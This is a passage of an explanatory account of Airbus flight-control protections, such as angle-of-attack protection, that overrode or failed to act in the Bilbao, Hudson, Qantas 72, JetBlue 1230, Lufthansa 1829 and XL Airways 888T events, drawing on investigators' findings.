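The pilot flying was 24, had 423 hours of flying experience and was training on the A320 under the captain's supervision. The crew had met 55-knot winds at 6,000 feet, but a minute before touchdown the tower reported only 8 knots. Strong winds across the mountains south of Bilbao can create rolling eddies with powerful updrafts and downdrafts, and CIAIAC suspected that the aircraft had flown through some of these. Six aircraft had diverted from Bilbao to Vitoria that afternoon, but five others landed normally at Bilbao in the hour before the accident.

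The crew switched off the autopilot at 400 feet. Shortly before 100 feet an updraft lifted the aircraft, and the pilot flying pushed the stick forward. Then a downdraft cut the angle of attack by 5 degrees, and he pulled back, as did the captain. A second strong updraft raised the angle again, and at about 80 feet a growing tailwind reduced the airspeed by 6 knots within a second.

The two sidesticks on an A320 are not connected. If both pilots move them at once, the computers add the inputs and a recorded voice announces "dual input", unless either pilot presses a button to cut out the other's stick. At Bilbao the combined pull soon exceeded 10 degrees.

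The ground-proximity system sounded its "sink rate" warning twice. Below 50 feet the captain selected full thrust to abandon the landing, but the engines were idling and needed time to speed up. Despite the pilots' combined pull, the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, moved no more than 3 degrees, and the aircraft's pitch angle stayed below 2 degrees.

The nose gear hit first and collapsed. The pilots regained pitch control only after the impact, when the software switched to its ground mode. The aircraft stopped after 1,100 metres. Twenty-five people were injured, one seriously, and CIAIAC estimated that all the injuries happened during the evacuation. The aircraft had flown only 1,149 hours, but it was beyond economic repair.

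### How a harder pull activated the limit

With the flaps fully extended, the protection was supposed to activate at an angle of attack of 12 degrees and keep the angle from exceeding 15. The angle at Bilbao never went above 10. The protection activated anyway because the software compared the threshold with a forecast of the angle:

anticipated angle = actual angle + (rate of change of the angle × f)

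The factor f was 0 up to 5 degrees of backward stick, rose linearly to 1 at 10 degrees, and stayed at 1 beyond that. If the rate is in degrees per second, an f of 1 amounts to projecting one second ahead.

Suppose that the angle of attack is 8 degrees and rising by 5 degrees per second:

| Backward stick | f | Anticipated angle | Protection (threshold 12°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° or less | 0 | 8° | Inactive |
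| 7.5° | 0.5 | 10.5° | Inactive |
| 10° or more | 1 | 13° | Active |

The wing is in the same state in all three rows. Only the pilot who pulls hardest meets the limit.

Adding the two pilots' stick inputs together made activation more likely. If one pilot in the example pulls back by 6 degrees, f is 0.2 and the anticipated angle is 9 degrees. If both pilots do so, the computers register 12 degrees of stick and the anticipated angle rises to 13, which activates the protection even though neither pilot has pulled hard. CIAIAC thought the protection would probably not have activated at Bilbao if only one pilot had been pulling.

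Airbus had added the forecast so that the protection would activate earlier in very aggressive manoeuvres. This makes sense, because an aircraft that is pitching up fast can overshoot a limit before the elevators can stop it. The forecast was multiplied by f, so it counted only when a pilot was pulling back on the sidestick, and a gust alone could not set it off. But the rule did not distinguish a rise in angle of attack caused by the pull from one caused by a gust. At Bilbao the pilots were pulling against the downdraft when the next updraft arrived, and the software projected the effect of a brief gust as though it would continue.

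The recorder data do not show exactly when the protection activated. During the critical second, the angle of attack rose at an average of only 3 or 4 degrees per second. CIAIAC concluded that the forecast angle could have passed 12 degrees only if the rate had been very high for a fraction of that second.

### Why the nose stayed down

The false forecast explains why the protection activated, but only partly why the nose failed to rise afterwards. In ordinary flight, the stick position on an A320 commands a load factor. Once the protection is active, the stick position instead commands an angle of attack between the threshold and the maximum. A full pull should therefore have raised the angle from 10 degrees towards 15.

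The likely explanation is a damping term in the protection. An aircraft flying at a high angle of attack tends to enter a phugoid, a slow oscillation in which it climbs and loses speed, then descends and regains it. To damp this, the software lowered the angle of attack when the aircraft was slowing down and raised it when the aircraft was speeding up, which is useful when the aircraft is well above the ground. At Bilbao the tailwind had just reduced the airspeed, and CIAIAC suggested, only as a possibility, that the software responded as it would to a phugoid and lowered the nose just as the aircraft reached the runway.

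To cancel the protection, a pilot had to push the stick 8 degrees forward for at least 0.2 seconds, or half a degree forward for more than half a second while the angle of attack was below the maximum. Releasing the stick did not cancel it. Both pilots kept pulling back, as pilots sinking fast towards a runway have good reason to do.

The protection that adds thrust automatically is inactive below 100 feet on landing. CIAIAC believed this protection would probably have activated if the aircraft had met the windshear higher up. At Bilbao the pilots got neither the best climb nor the automatic thrust that John Lauber of Airbus had cited in defence of hard limits.

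### Whether the protection prevented a stall

Airbus worked out the winds from the differences between the recorded flight and a computer simulation of it. When it reran the simulation with those winds and the pilots' stick movements, the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the real one had, and CIAIAC inferred that the aircraft had performed as designed. That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Airbus had chosen the winds to account for the differences. Airbus also could not reproduce the accident with earlier versions of the software, which had no forecast, and this is more convincing evidence.

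Some pilots thought the protection might have done more good than harm. In *Pilot Commands TOGA; A320 lands anyway* (2001), a forum thread that began with an *Aviation Week* article on the accident, one contributor with experience of accident investigations pointed out that windshear near the ground can push a wing past its stalling angle whatever the pilot does. An unprotected aircraft might then have stalled and hit the ground out of control. Another contributor replied that Airbus would have had no reason to change the software if the pilots could not have recovered anyway.

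In the recorder data, the angle of attack stayed at least 5 degrees below the maximum that the protection allowed, which is evidence that the protection did not prevent a stall. The angle would have risen further if the elevators had followed the pilots' commands. But the earlier software would also have activated stall protection if the actual angle had reached the threshold, so the pilots could have had more control without losing that safeguard.

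It is less clear how much a proper flare would have softened the landing. CIAIAC did not give a touchdown speed for the simulations with the earlier software. The approach to that runway is steeper than usual, at 3.35 degrees instead of 3, and the crew selected full thrust very late. CIAIAC thought the crew might have been able to level off before hitting the runway if they had tried to abandon the landing earlier.

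Another pilot in the thread blamed the crew for pushing forward in the updraft, which added to the descent just before the downdraft that usually follows. The later pull could still have been correct even if that criticism is fair. CIAIAC attributed the accident to the protection activating under a combination of gusts and simultaneous stick movements that the designers had not considered. It also recommended that Iberia train its pilots not to use both sticks at once and restrict what trainees may do in difficult weather.

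### The redesign

Airbus sent operators a temporary procedure on 23 March 2001, about six weeks after the accident, and France made it compulsory three days later. In gusty conditions, pilots had to land with less flap and more speed, and to abandon the landing at once if the "sink rate" warning sounded below 200 feet. Using less flap raised the protection's threshold from 12 to 14.5 degrees, so in the worked example above, even a full pull would not trigger it.

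According to the French order (GSAC, 2001), the procedure did not apply in alternate law because this protection was inactive there. An A320 enters alternate law when it loses some of its systems.

The permanent repair was a new version of the software, certified in mid-2001. It made two changes:

- The rate of change no longer counted towards activating the protection.
- Below 200 feet, a pilot could cancel the protection without pushing forward. It was enough to ease the pull to less than 8 degrees while the angle of attack was more than 2 degrees below the threshold.

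*Aviation Week* reported that Airbus was making the change to increase the crew's authority. The increase was limited, because Airbus kept the hard limit and corrected only the rule for applying it.

Flight International reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified the protection. CIAIAC also found an earlier accident in which the protection had activated wrongly. In September 1999, an A320 landing in Canada on a turbulent night touched down short and hit construction barriers after the protection prevented a gentle flare. Optical illusions and the crew's late recognition of the danger were also causes.

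GSAC's order described the fault as a "possible malfunction of the ELAC logic" (the ELAC is the computer that controls the elevators). But Airbus's simulation indicated that the computer had followed its specification. In the terms Ladkin used about Warsaw, the error was in the requirements. CIAIAC considered the forecast appropriate in other phases of flight but not just before landing. France gave airlines until the end of 2002 to install the new software. The FAA issued its own requirement, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A319 and A320 Series Airplanes*, in December 2003.

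### The same protection on the Hudson River

The redesign did not remove the damping term, which affected the landing of US Airways flight 1549 on 15 January 2009. The A320, with 155 people on board, struck a flock of Canada geese after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

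According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the stall protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. Sullenberger pulled back progressively below 100 feet and held the stick fully back for the last two seconds. Although he was commanding the maximum angle of attack, 17.5 degrees for the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the aircraft hit the water at 13 to 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees short.

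In its report, the NTSB attributed this to "features" of the protection that can weaken a pilot's commands. Its separate performance study, as quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* (2017), identified a phugoid damping term, the kind of function that CIAIAC had suspected at Bilbao. The pitch angle rose from 9.5 to 11 degrees during the last seven seconds and then returned to 9.5, even with the stick fully back. Airbus's procedure for landing on water called for about 11 degrees.

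The protection weakened a correct command from Sullenberger, so the case counts as an override. Unlike at Bilbao, the danger was real. In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was flying 15 to 19 knots below its lowest recommended speed, while Sullenberger believed he was safely above it. A spoken low-speed warning might have alerted him, but the software suppressed it whenever a ground-proximity alert sounded, and 15 of those alerts sounded during the descent. The activation was therefore justified, but it is uncertain how much the damping then weakened his command.

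The NTSB also noted that the protection let Sullenberger pull the stick fully back without any risk of stalling, when he was under great stress and had misjudged his speed. Such protection can also help when the engines are working. The French BEA's investigation report *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on its approach to Paris in 2012 without the crew noticing. The protection activated, and the aircraft came to no harm.

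The aircraft on the Hudson was descending at about 750 feet per minute when it touched the water. The impact damaged the fuselage and seriously injured five people. One contributor to the forum thread, with a background in flight-control software, guessed that the missing few degrees would have reduced the descent to about 600 feet per minute. Others answered that without the protection the aircraft might have stalled and hit harder. Nobody had a simulation to support either view. The contributor's proposal to remove the damping but keep the maximum angle would avoid most of the objection about stalling.

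The NTSB put more weight on the low speed, which left little energy for slowing the descent. Its simulator trials partly support this. In 12 usable runs, pilots aimed to reach the water at an angle of half a degree below the horizontal. Eleven runs ended at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, compared with 3.4 degrees on the actual flight. An Airbus test pilot made the one shallow landing, at 0.2 degrees, after approaching fast, levelling off just above the water and letting the speed fall. Most of the pilots landed steeply even though they knew what to expect, so the damping is unlikely to fully explain the hard impact.

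The NTSB stated that the aircraft delivered its maximum performance at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the unused 3.5 degrees. It still did not ask Airbus to change the damping. It found that Airbus's training material did not tell pilots that the protection could weaken their commands in this way, and recommended that the FAA require airlines to teach pilots about this.

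## Qantas 72 (2008): one faulty unit and two uncommanded dives

The automation on Qantas flight 72 used a false measurement of the angle of attack, unlike the automation on SAS 751, Lufthansa 2904 and Iberia 1456, which used accurate measurements. The vane that measured the angle worked properly. The error arose in an air data inertial reference unit, which turns signals from the vane and other sensors into numbers for the flight computers.

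An A330 carries three of these units so that it can fly safely if one fails. On 7 October 2008, one failed while the other two sent correct values throughout the flight. The computers still put the aircraft into a dive twice, and each time the captain's sidestick had no effect for at least about two seconds.

### From the first false value to the landing

According to the ATSB, unit 1 began sending false data at 0440:26 Universal Time (early afternoon local time). Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and Captain Kevin Sullivan took manual control. The first officer had just left for a rest break, so a less experienced second officer was in the right-hand seat.

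Over the next two minutes the crew heard at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. The speed and altitude on Sullivan's display jumped about, but the other pilot's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so he flew by those. None of the messages pointed to a problem with the flight controls, but Sullivan did not trust what he was seeing and asked the second officer to call the first officer back.

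The second officer was making that call at 0442:27 when the nose dropped, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. Sullivan pulled back within about a second. The aircraft fell 150 feet before it responded, and a total of 690 feet over 23 seconds. The recorder registered a vertical acceleration of minus 0.8 g, which threw people upwards almost as hard as gravity normally holds them down. Nearly everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling.

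At 0445:08, while the crew were working through the fault messages, the nose dropped again. This dive was shallower, at 3.5 degrees, and the aircraft lost 400 feet over 15 seconds. Sullivan diverted to Learmonth, a remote airport in Western Australia, and landed at 0532 with the false warnings still sounding. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

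### Three values and a memory

A system with three sensors for the same quantity usually takes the median, or middle value, of their readings. One wild reading then cannot do any harm, because it will never be in the middle. The A330's computers used the median for most measurements, but not for the angle of attack.

The reason was that vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes can misread in the same way and cause the computers to reject the correct left-hand value. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares most of the A330's systems, both right-hand values were wrong for a time and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. On Lufthansa flight 1829 in 2014, two vanes that froze in the same position also caused the correct value to be rejected.

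Airbus had taken the original rule from the A320. After the test flight it wrote a new one:

- In normal use, the computers averaged values 1 and 2, and limited how fast the result could change.
- They compared all three values 25 times a second. If one of them stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as value 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, they stopped using the current values and held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
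- At the end of the 1.2 seconds they took a fresh average of values 1 and 2. For this one sample they did not limit the change or check for a deviation that should start another hold.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so it required the computers to take a new value before starting another hold. The rule dealt well with most faults. If an error lasted, the computers would reject the unit after one second, and a single brief error would be over before the hold ended.

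It failed if a second brief error was present at the moment the hold ended. The table follows the first dive as Airbus reconstructed it:

| Seconds after first spike began | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value used | What the computers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged the two values |
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Held the last good result |
| Less than 1 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Kept unit 1, because the spike had been too short for rejection |
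| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Accepted the new average |
| About 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling from 26° | Returned gradually to the correct value |

The median at 1.2 seconds would still have been about 2.3 degrees. The limit on how fast the result could change was meant to keep sudden errors out, but the last row shows that it also slowed the removal of the error once it was in.

The timing in the table comes from a simulation. The flight recorder stored the angle of attack only once a second, too rarely to capture the spikes exactly, so Airbus varied the length of the second spike until the simulated elevators moved as the real ones had. A match obtained by adjusting the input is weak evidence by itself, but the flight recorder showed a spike of 50.6 degrees just before each dive. The simulation also ruled out turbulence and the pilots' stick movements as causes.

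### What the computers commanded

Two functions responded to the false angle, and the computers added their commands. The stall protection, which Airbus calls high angle of attack protection, moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down. The other function, anti pitch-up compensation, added 6 degrees. It counters the nose rising further when the tips of a swept wing stall first, which can happen at high speed and moves the lift forward. It works only above 65 per cent of the speed of sound, with the landing gear and flaps retracted.

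The total of 10 degrees matched the recorder data and was close to the most that the two functions could command. They stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, until the value in use fell back below their threshold. During that time, Sullivan's sidestick inputs could not affect the aircraft's pitch.

The second dive needed a more complicated pattern, with at least four spikes and two holds. In the simulation that matched it, the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The controls dropped to alternate law partway through, which removed the stall protection and left only the 6 degrees from the compensation.

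The computers' checks on themselves caused the change to alternate law. Each of the three main flight computers has two channels that make the same calculations and compare results. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the spikes led them to different results, and the computers registered faults and handed control from one to another. After the second dive began, none of the main computers could run normal law. These checks made a third dive of the same size unlikely, but they worked too slowly to stop the first. Separate teams had programmed the two channels, which guards against coding mistakes, but both teams had worked from the same specification, which contained the gap.

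Below 500 feet, a two-second delay on the stall protection would have blocked a dive of this kind, because the flight computers would have rejected the unit if a spike had lasted that long. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing. If the accepted angle of attack had been above 30 degrees instead of 26, the controls would have switched to alternate law, the stall protection would not have acted, and the dive would have been smaller.

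### The captain's account

Sullivan had flown fighters for the US Navy before joining Qantas. In Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, he called the event a "psychotic takeover". He first pulled the stick fully back, and when nothing happened he released it and made small nose-up movements until the aircraft responded. He credited this response to Navy training in loss of control, and said that nothing in his airline training had helped him that day. He thought that most pilots would not have let go of the stick.

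Control returned when the false value decayed. Releasing the stick did not restore it but probably made the recovery gentler. The ATSB noted that a startled pilot could easily have overcorrected, and that a large command still in place when control returned would have thrown people about more violently. It judged Sullivan's inputs to be the right size.

The crew could have prevented the dives only by switching off the air-data part of unit 1, and the ATSB did not think it reasonable to expect this of them. The only fault message about the unit concerned its data on the aircraft's motion and position, because the unit had not flagged its air data as invalid. The pilots also had no reason to think a bad instrument reading could make the aircraft dive.

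Sullivan developed post-traumatic stress disorder and stopped flying in 2016. He told the magazine that automation "is great when it works", but asked what a pilot is supposed to do when it does not. Airbus replied that automation had reduced accidents and that the company was committed to ensuring that control ultimately rests with the crew. A reduction in accidents is compatible with Sullivan's complaint, but the A330's crew did not have ultimate control during the two dives.

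### Altitude under the wrong label

The false angle of 50.6 degrees was probably the aircraft's altitude, labelled as an angle of attack. The unit sends each number as 32 binary digits. Eight of them form a label that identifies the quantity, and up to 19 carry the value. The amount each digit represents depends on the label. The digit that represents 32,768 feet in an altitude represents 45 degrees in an angle of attack, and each smaller digit represents half as much as the one before it.

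When an altitude of 37,000 feet is written in binary, its two largest nonzero digits represent 32,768 and 4,096 feet. Labelled as angle of attack, the same digits represent 45 and 5.625 degrees, which add up to the recorded value of 50.625 degrees. The remaining 136 feet would add less than 0.2 degrees, too little for the recorder to register.

The match was strongest for the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), where 88 per cent of the false values agreed exactly with the altitude at the time. For the angle of attack, the first spikes matched the altitude but some later ones did not, possibly because the unit was sending old values from its memory. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor was intermittently combining the value of one quantity with the label of another. The unit checked its values against permitted ranges, but only before adding the labels. A check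 after labelling would not have caught the false angles of attack, because the permitted range ran up to 90 degrees.

The investigators never found out what started the fault. They considered a software bug, corrupted software, a broken component, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and judged each of them unlikely. The possible sources of interference included a naval radio station near Learmonth, which had attracted press attention. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but they had too little evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

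In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had produced the same kind of false data for about 30 minutes until the crew switched it off, but the flight path was not affected. The unit passed a test on the ground and went back into service. A similar unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way in December 2008. These two failures and the one on Qantas 72 are the only known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation by units of this model. Two of the three involved the same unit, which suggests a slight weakness in its hardware and is hard to explain by chance particle strikes alone.

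### Why reviews and tests missed the gap

Airbus's safety assessment of the flight controls, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, had listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" among the consequences of a false high angle of attack. But Airbus identified only one way this could happen, which was for two units to be wrong at the same time, and calculated the probability of that at less than one in a billion per flight hour. It believed the rule could cope with any fault in a single unit.

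Such an assessment draws partly on a list of the ways each part can fail. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes. Airbus knew that single spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. Simulations and test flights did not expose the problem either, because engineers cannot test every combination of inputs and choose the ones they have some reason to worry about. Engineers who did not already suspect the problem would have had little reason to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

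The alternative was to start from the rule itself and check how it would treat every kind of input in each mode, especially when changing between modes. The ATSB thought this would probably have exposed the gap and was feasible for a small change to a critical function. Nearly 20 years later, it could not establish how much of this analysis Airbus had done. EASA, the European regulator, told the investigators that a certifying authority would not normally look closely at a change of this type, so regulators were unlikely to catch the mistake either.

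As at Warsaw and Bilbao, the software met its specification, but the specification was incomplete. The ATSB doubted that this description was of much use. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have helped, but someone would have had to think of them to write it. The ATSB was more interested in how engineers search for such cases, and found very little research on the subject. Mike Walker, who led the investigation, told Flight Safety Australia that technology had undoubtedly made flying safer, but that "increasing the complexity of your design can increase the risk".

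### One dive in 28 million hours

Certification rules allow less severe failures to occur more often. The ATSB classed this failure as "hazardous", which covers serious injury to a small proportion of the people on board. It thought the loss of the aircraft very unlikely, so it did not class the failure as "catastrophic". The limit for a hazardous failure is one in 10 million flight hours. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with only this one accident of its kind, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or roughly a third of the limit.

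One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, and its upper end is twice the limit. The average also includes aircraft that could not have had this fault, since only about 44 per cent of the fleet carried this model of unit at the end of 2008. If that share had been constant, the rate for those aircraft would be about 8 × 10⁻⁸, only slightly below the limit. Airbus's own target was stricter, at less than one in a billion hours, and the observed rate was about 36 times that.

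Airbus changed the rule even though it was compliant. Eight days after the accident, it told crews to switch off both parts of a unit if a fault message of this type appeared. When the unit on the other Qantas aircraft failed that December, its crew did so within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then rewrote the software without the 1.2-second memory. The new version also checks each angle-of-attack value for repeated jumps and rejects the unit if it finds them. Qantas had installed the new software on all its A330s by November 2009.

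### JetBlue 1230 and the question of radiation

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 carrying 124 people from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command from its pilots while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's account as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), but 22 people suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

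In this incident, the autopilot was flying, stayed engaged, and corrected the dive itself, so this was not an override. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a protection like the A330's commanded the movement. The incident resembles Qantas 72 in the type of fault, in which one of several computers goes wrong and the aircraft moves before the others can compensate.

The computer was an ELAC, which controls the elevators on an A320. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* describes a JetBlue service report that identified the aircraft's second ELAC as faulty. A notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to another.

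Four weeks later Airbus told airlines that ELACs running software version L104 were vulnerable to solar flares. In a notice quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, Airbus warned that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, which meant returning to version L103+. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, and Airbus soon reported that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

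The role of radiation in the dive is disputed. Airbus's notice linked the vulnerability to solar flares, while the NTSB's account does not mention radiation and lists the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". Both could be right, since radiation can corrupt data in a chip and the software then determines whether the corruption reaches the elevators. The remedy suggests that the software played a large part, because the older version was acceptable on the same type of computer. But even if the computer is vulnerable to radiation, something else may have caused this dive. After investigating Qantas 72 for three years, the ATSB could neither confirm nor rule out a particle strike.

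The NTSB issued a preliminary report on 29 January 2026. It describes the investigation, including an examination of the ELACs at their manufacturer's plant in France, but does not yet give a cause.

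## Lufthansa 1829 (2014): two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one

On Lufthansa flight 1829, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors were wrong, whereas on Qantas 72 only one of three units sent false data. The Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao towards Munich on 5 November 2014, with 109 people on board, when its stall protection pushed the nose down. It lost about 4,000 feet, and for most of the next hour the pilots had to hold the sidestick well back to stay level. Nobody was hurt.

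### The climb and the dive

The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, traces the problem to a few minutes after take-off. The aircraft had stood overnight at Bilbao and left in rain. Near 19,500 feet, where the air was −35 °C, vane 1 stuck at a reading of 4.2 degrees. A minute later, vane 2 stuck at 4.6 degrees. Both stayed stuck for about an hour and a half.

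An Airbus speed display includes a strip that marks the speed at which the stall protection would activate. As the aircraft neared 31,000 feet, the captain saw this strip rising unusually fast. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the climb rate from 800 to 500 feet per minute to gain speed. He then disconnected the autopilot and briefly lowered the nose.

Over 15 seconds, the co-pilot pulled the stick back by up to three-quarters of its travel, but the nose kept dropping, from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below, and the descent rate reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he said that the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the nose began to rise. Eighty-eight seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was stable at 27,000 feet.

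### A threshold that falls as speed rises

A wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach numbers, so the computers lower both the protection's threshold and the maximum angle the pilot can command as the aircraft speeds up. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot at Mach 0.675, the threshold was 4.2 degrees and the maximum was 5.8. According to Airbus's analysis, the computers were using an angle of attack 0.3 degrees above the threshold, or about 4.5.

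The true angle of attack was probably a little under 4 degrees, because the nose was 4.5 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft was climbing at 500 feet per minute, which at that speed is a slope of less than 1 degree. An error of well under a degree was therefore enough to activate the protection.

Disconnecting the autopilot was the immediate trigger. While the autopilot is on, the protection activates only when the angle is one degree above the threshold. Taking manual control was a sensible precaution, but it removed that extra degree. It may only have made the dive happen sooner, since the autopilot would have disconnected by itself if the aircraft had sped up enough to lower the threshold to 3.5 degrees.

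With the vanes frozen, the protection then fed itself:

1. The computers lowered the nose to bring the measured angle down to the threshold.
2. The true angle fell, but the measured angle stayed at about 4.5 degrees.
3. The aircraft gained speed in the descent, which lowered the threshold further.
4. The gap between the measured angle and the threshold widened, and the computers kept lowering the nose.

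The co-pilot had been trying to gain speed, which is the right response to an approaching stall, but here doing so made matters worse.

As at Bilbao, the stick now commanded an angle of attack. To stop the nose dropping, the pilots had to command at least 4.5 degrees, the frozen value that the computers were measuring. As the threshold and the maximum fell, this required pulling the stick further back. In level flight at Mach 0.79, it took two-thirds of the stick's backward travel. If the commanded angle rises evenly with stick travel and the limits were still 1.6 degrees apart, the maximum was then about 5 degrees, about half a degree above the frozen value.

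At a higher Mach number, or with the vanes frozen at a slightly larger angle, the measured angle could have exceeded the maximum. The computers would then have lowered the nose whatever the pilots did. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) reproduces EASA's warning that, in the worst case, backward stick would not stop the dive, "even in the full backward position".

### Why the third sensor did not help

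Like the A330's computers, the A321's normally used only the readings from vanes 1 and 2, so the correct reading from vane 3 had no effect when the protection activated. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the computers rejected that reading about a minute into the dive because it disagreed with the other two, which were similar. This rejection came too late to have caused the dive, but it affected the recovery.

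Using the median would not have helped much. The median of the three readings (4.2, 4.6 and a little under 4 degrees) was 4.2, which equaled the threshold at that moment and would have exceeded it as soon as the aircraft sped up.

Comparing sensors works only if they are unlikely to fail together. When one event disables several supposedly independent parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure. As an invented example, suppose each vane has a 1 in 100,000 chance of freezing on a given flight. If the vanes freeze independently, vanes 1 and 2 will both freeze on one flight in 10 billion. But if one in ten of the events that freeze vane 1 also freezes vane 2, both will freeze on one flight in a million. Even a modest link between failures can remove most of the benefit of a spare.

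Ice can make several vanes fail together because they pass through the same rain and cold air. Vanes that freeze at about the same time in steady flight also freeze at nearly the same angle, so their readings agree. The manufacturer examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no dirt, damage or defect. The FAA attributed the blockage to water freezing beneath part of the vane, which would have left little to find after it melted.

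### Switching off sensors to regain control

The crew had levelled off but did not know what was wrong. The autopilot would not engage. The aircraft would not trim further nose-up, because the protection limits nose-up trim to its position when the protection activates. The pilots confirmed their airspeed by checking it against the pitch angle and engine power, but found no procedure in their handbook that fitted. Resetting two of the flight computers, one after the other, changed nothing.

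The aircraft had automatically sent the three angle-of-attack values to Lufthansa's maintenance staff at 0811, about seven minutes after the dive began. At 0824 the crew began exchanging text messages with the technicians. In one message they reported a fault code, "PH6 AOA3", which pointed to the only working sensor. The technicians suggested checking the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switching off that sensor's air-data unit, unit 3. The crew switched it off at 0836, saw no change and switched it on again.

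At 0852 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and suggested switching off their air-data units. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched off unit 2 at 0859. The controls dropped to alternate law, the stall protection stopped, and the pilots no longer had to pull on the stick. The autopilot and automatic trim worked again. The aircraft landed safely in Munich 50 minutes later.

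Switching off unit 2 was enough to remove the protection because the flight-control computers had already rejected unit 3, which had the good sensor. With both gone, the computers had only one source, and normal law requires more than one.

The emergency procedure that EASA made compulsory in December 2014 used the same method without requiring crews to diagnose the fault. They had to switch off two of the three air-data units immediately if the nose kept dropping despite backward stick while the speed was above the lowest they could normally select. They had to do the same if the protection strip jumped by more than 30 knots in a manoeuvre under autopilot, or if the maximum-angle strip completely covered the protection strip in steady flight.

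It did not matter which two units the crew chose. This was useful because a crew could compare the three angles only through the aircraft's maintenance system, according to a contributor to *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, a pilots' forum thread started by pacinolove (2012). But the remaining unit might be connected to a frozen vane, and according to the procedure, the displayed stall-warning speed could be wrong. The crew also lost stall protection and the ability to compare airspeeds from different units. These losses are substantial but much less dangerous than a dive that the stick cannot stop.

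### XL Airways 888T: a protection that never acted

Six years earlier, two frozen vanes had the opposite effect on an A320. Flight 888T was a check of the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. On 27 November 2008, the aircraft stalled while the crew were testing its stall protection near Perpignan, and it crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board.

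Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze at 32,000 feet. According to the extracts from BEA's final report in Albright (2016), the frozen sensors read 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the monitoring system did not alert the crew.

To test the protection, the crew had to slow down until it activated. On the A320 at Bilbao, the threshold with the flaps fully extended was 12 degrees, and readings stuck near 4 degrees could not reach a similar threshold. The speed display was also misleading because the computers calculated the protection speeds from the frozen angle. As the aircraft slowed, the strip showing those speeds moved down the scale, so the aircraft's speed could not reach it.

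On flight 888T, the captain pulled the stick back and waited. At 99 knots, with the nose 18.6 degrees above the horizon, vane 3 set off the stall warning. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, as pilots learn to do. But as the plane slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail to its full nose-up position. A working stall protection would have limited this movement, and the absence of that limit contributed to the failed recovery. The same limit hindered the pilots on flight 1829.

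The controls then dropped to direct law, in which the automatic trim does not work. A message to trim by hand appeared, but none of the pilots did so. High thrust was also pushing the nose up, and the captain could not hold it down even with the stick fully forward. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

| | Lufthansa 1829 | XL Airways 888T |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readings | About 4° | About 4° |
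| Change in speed afterwards | Faster | Slower |
| Protection threshold | Fell below the frozen reading | Stayed far above it |
| Real danger of a stall | No | Yes |
| Result | False activation | Missed activation |

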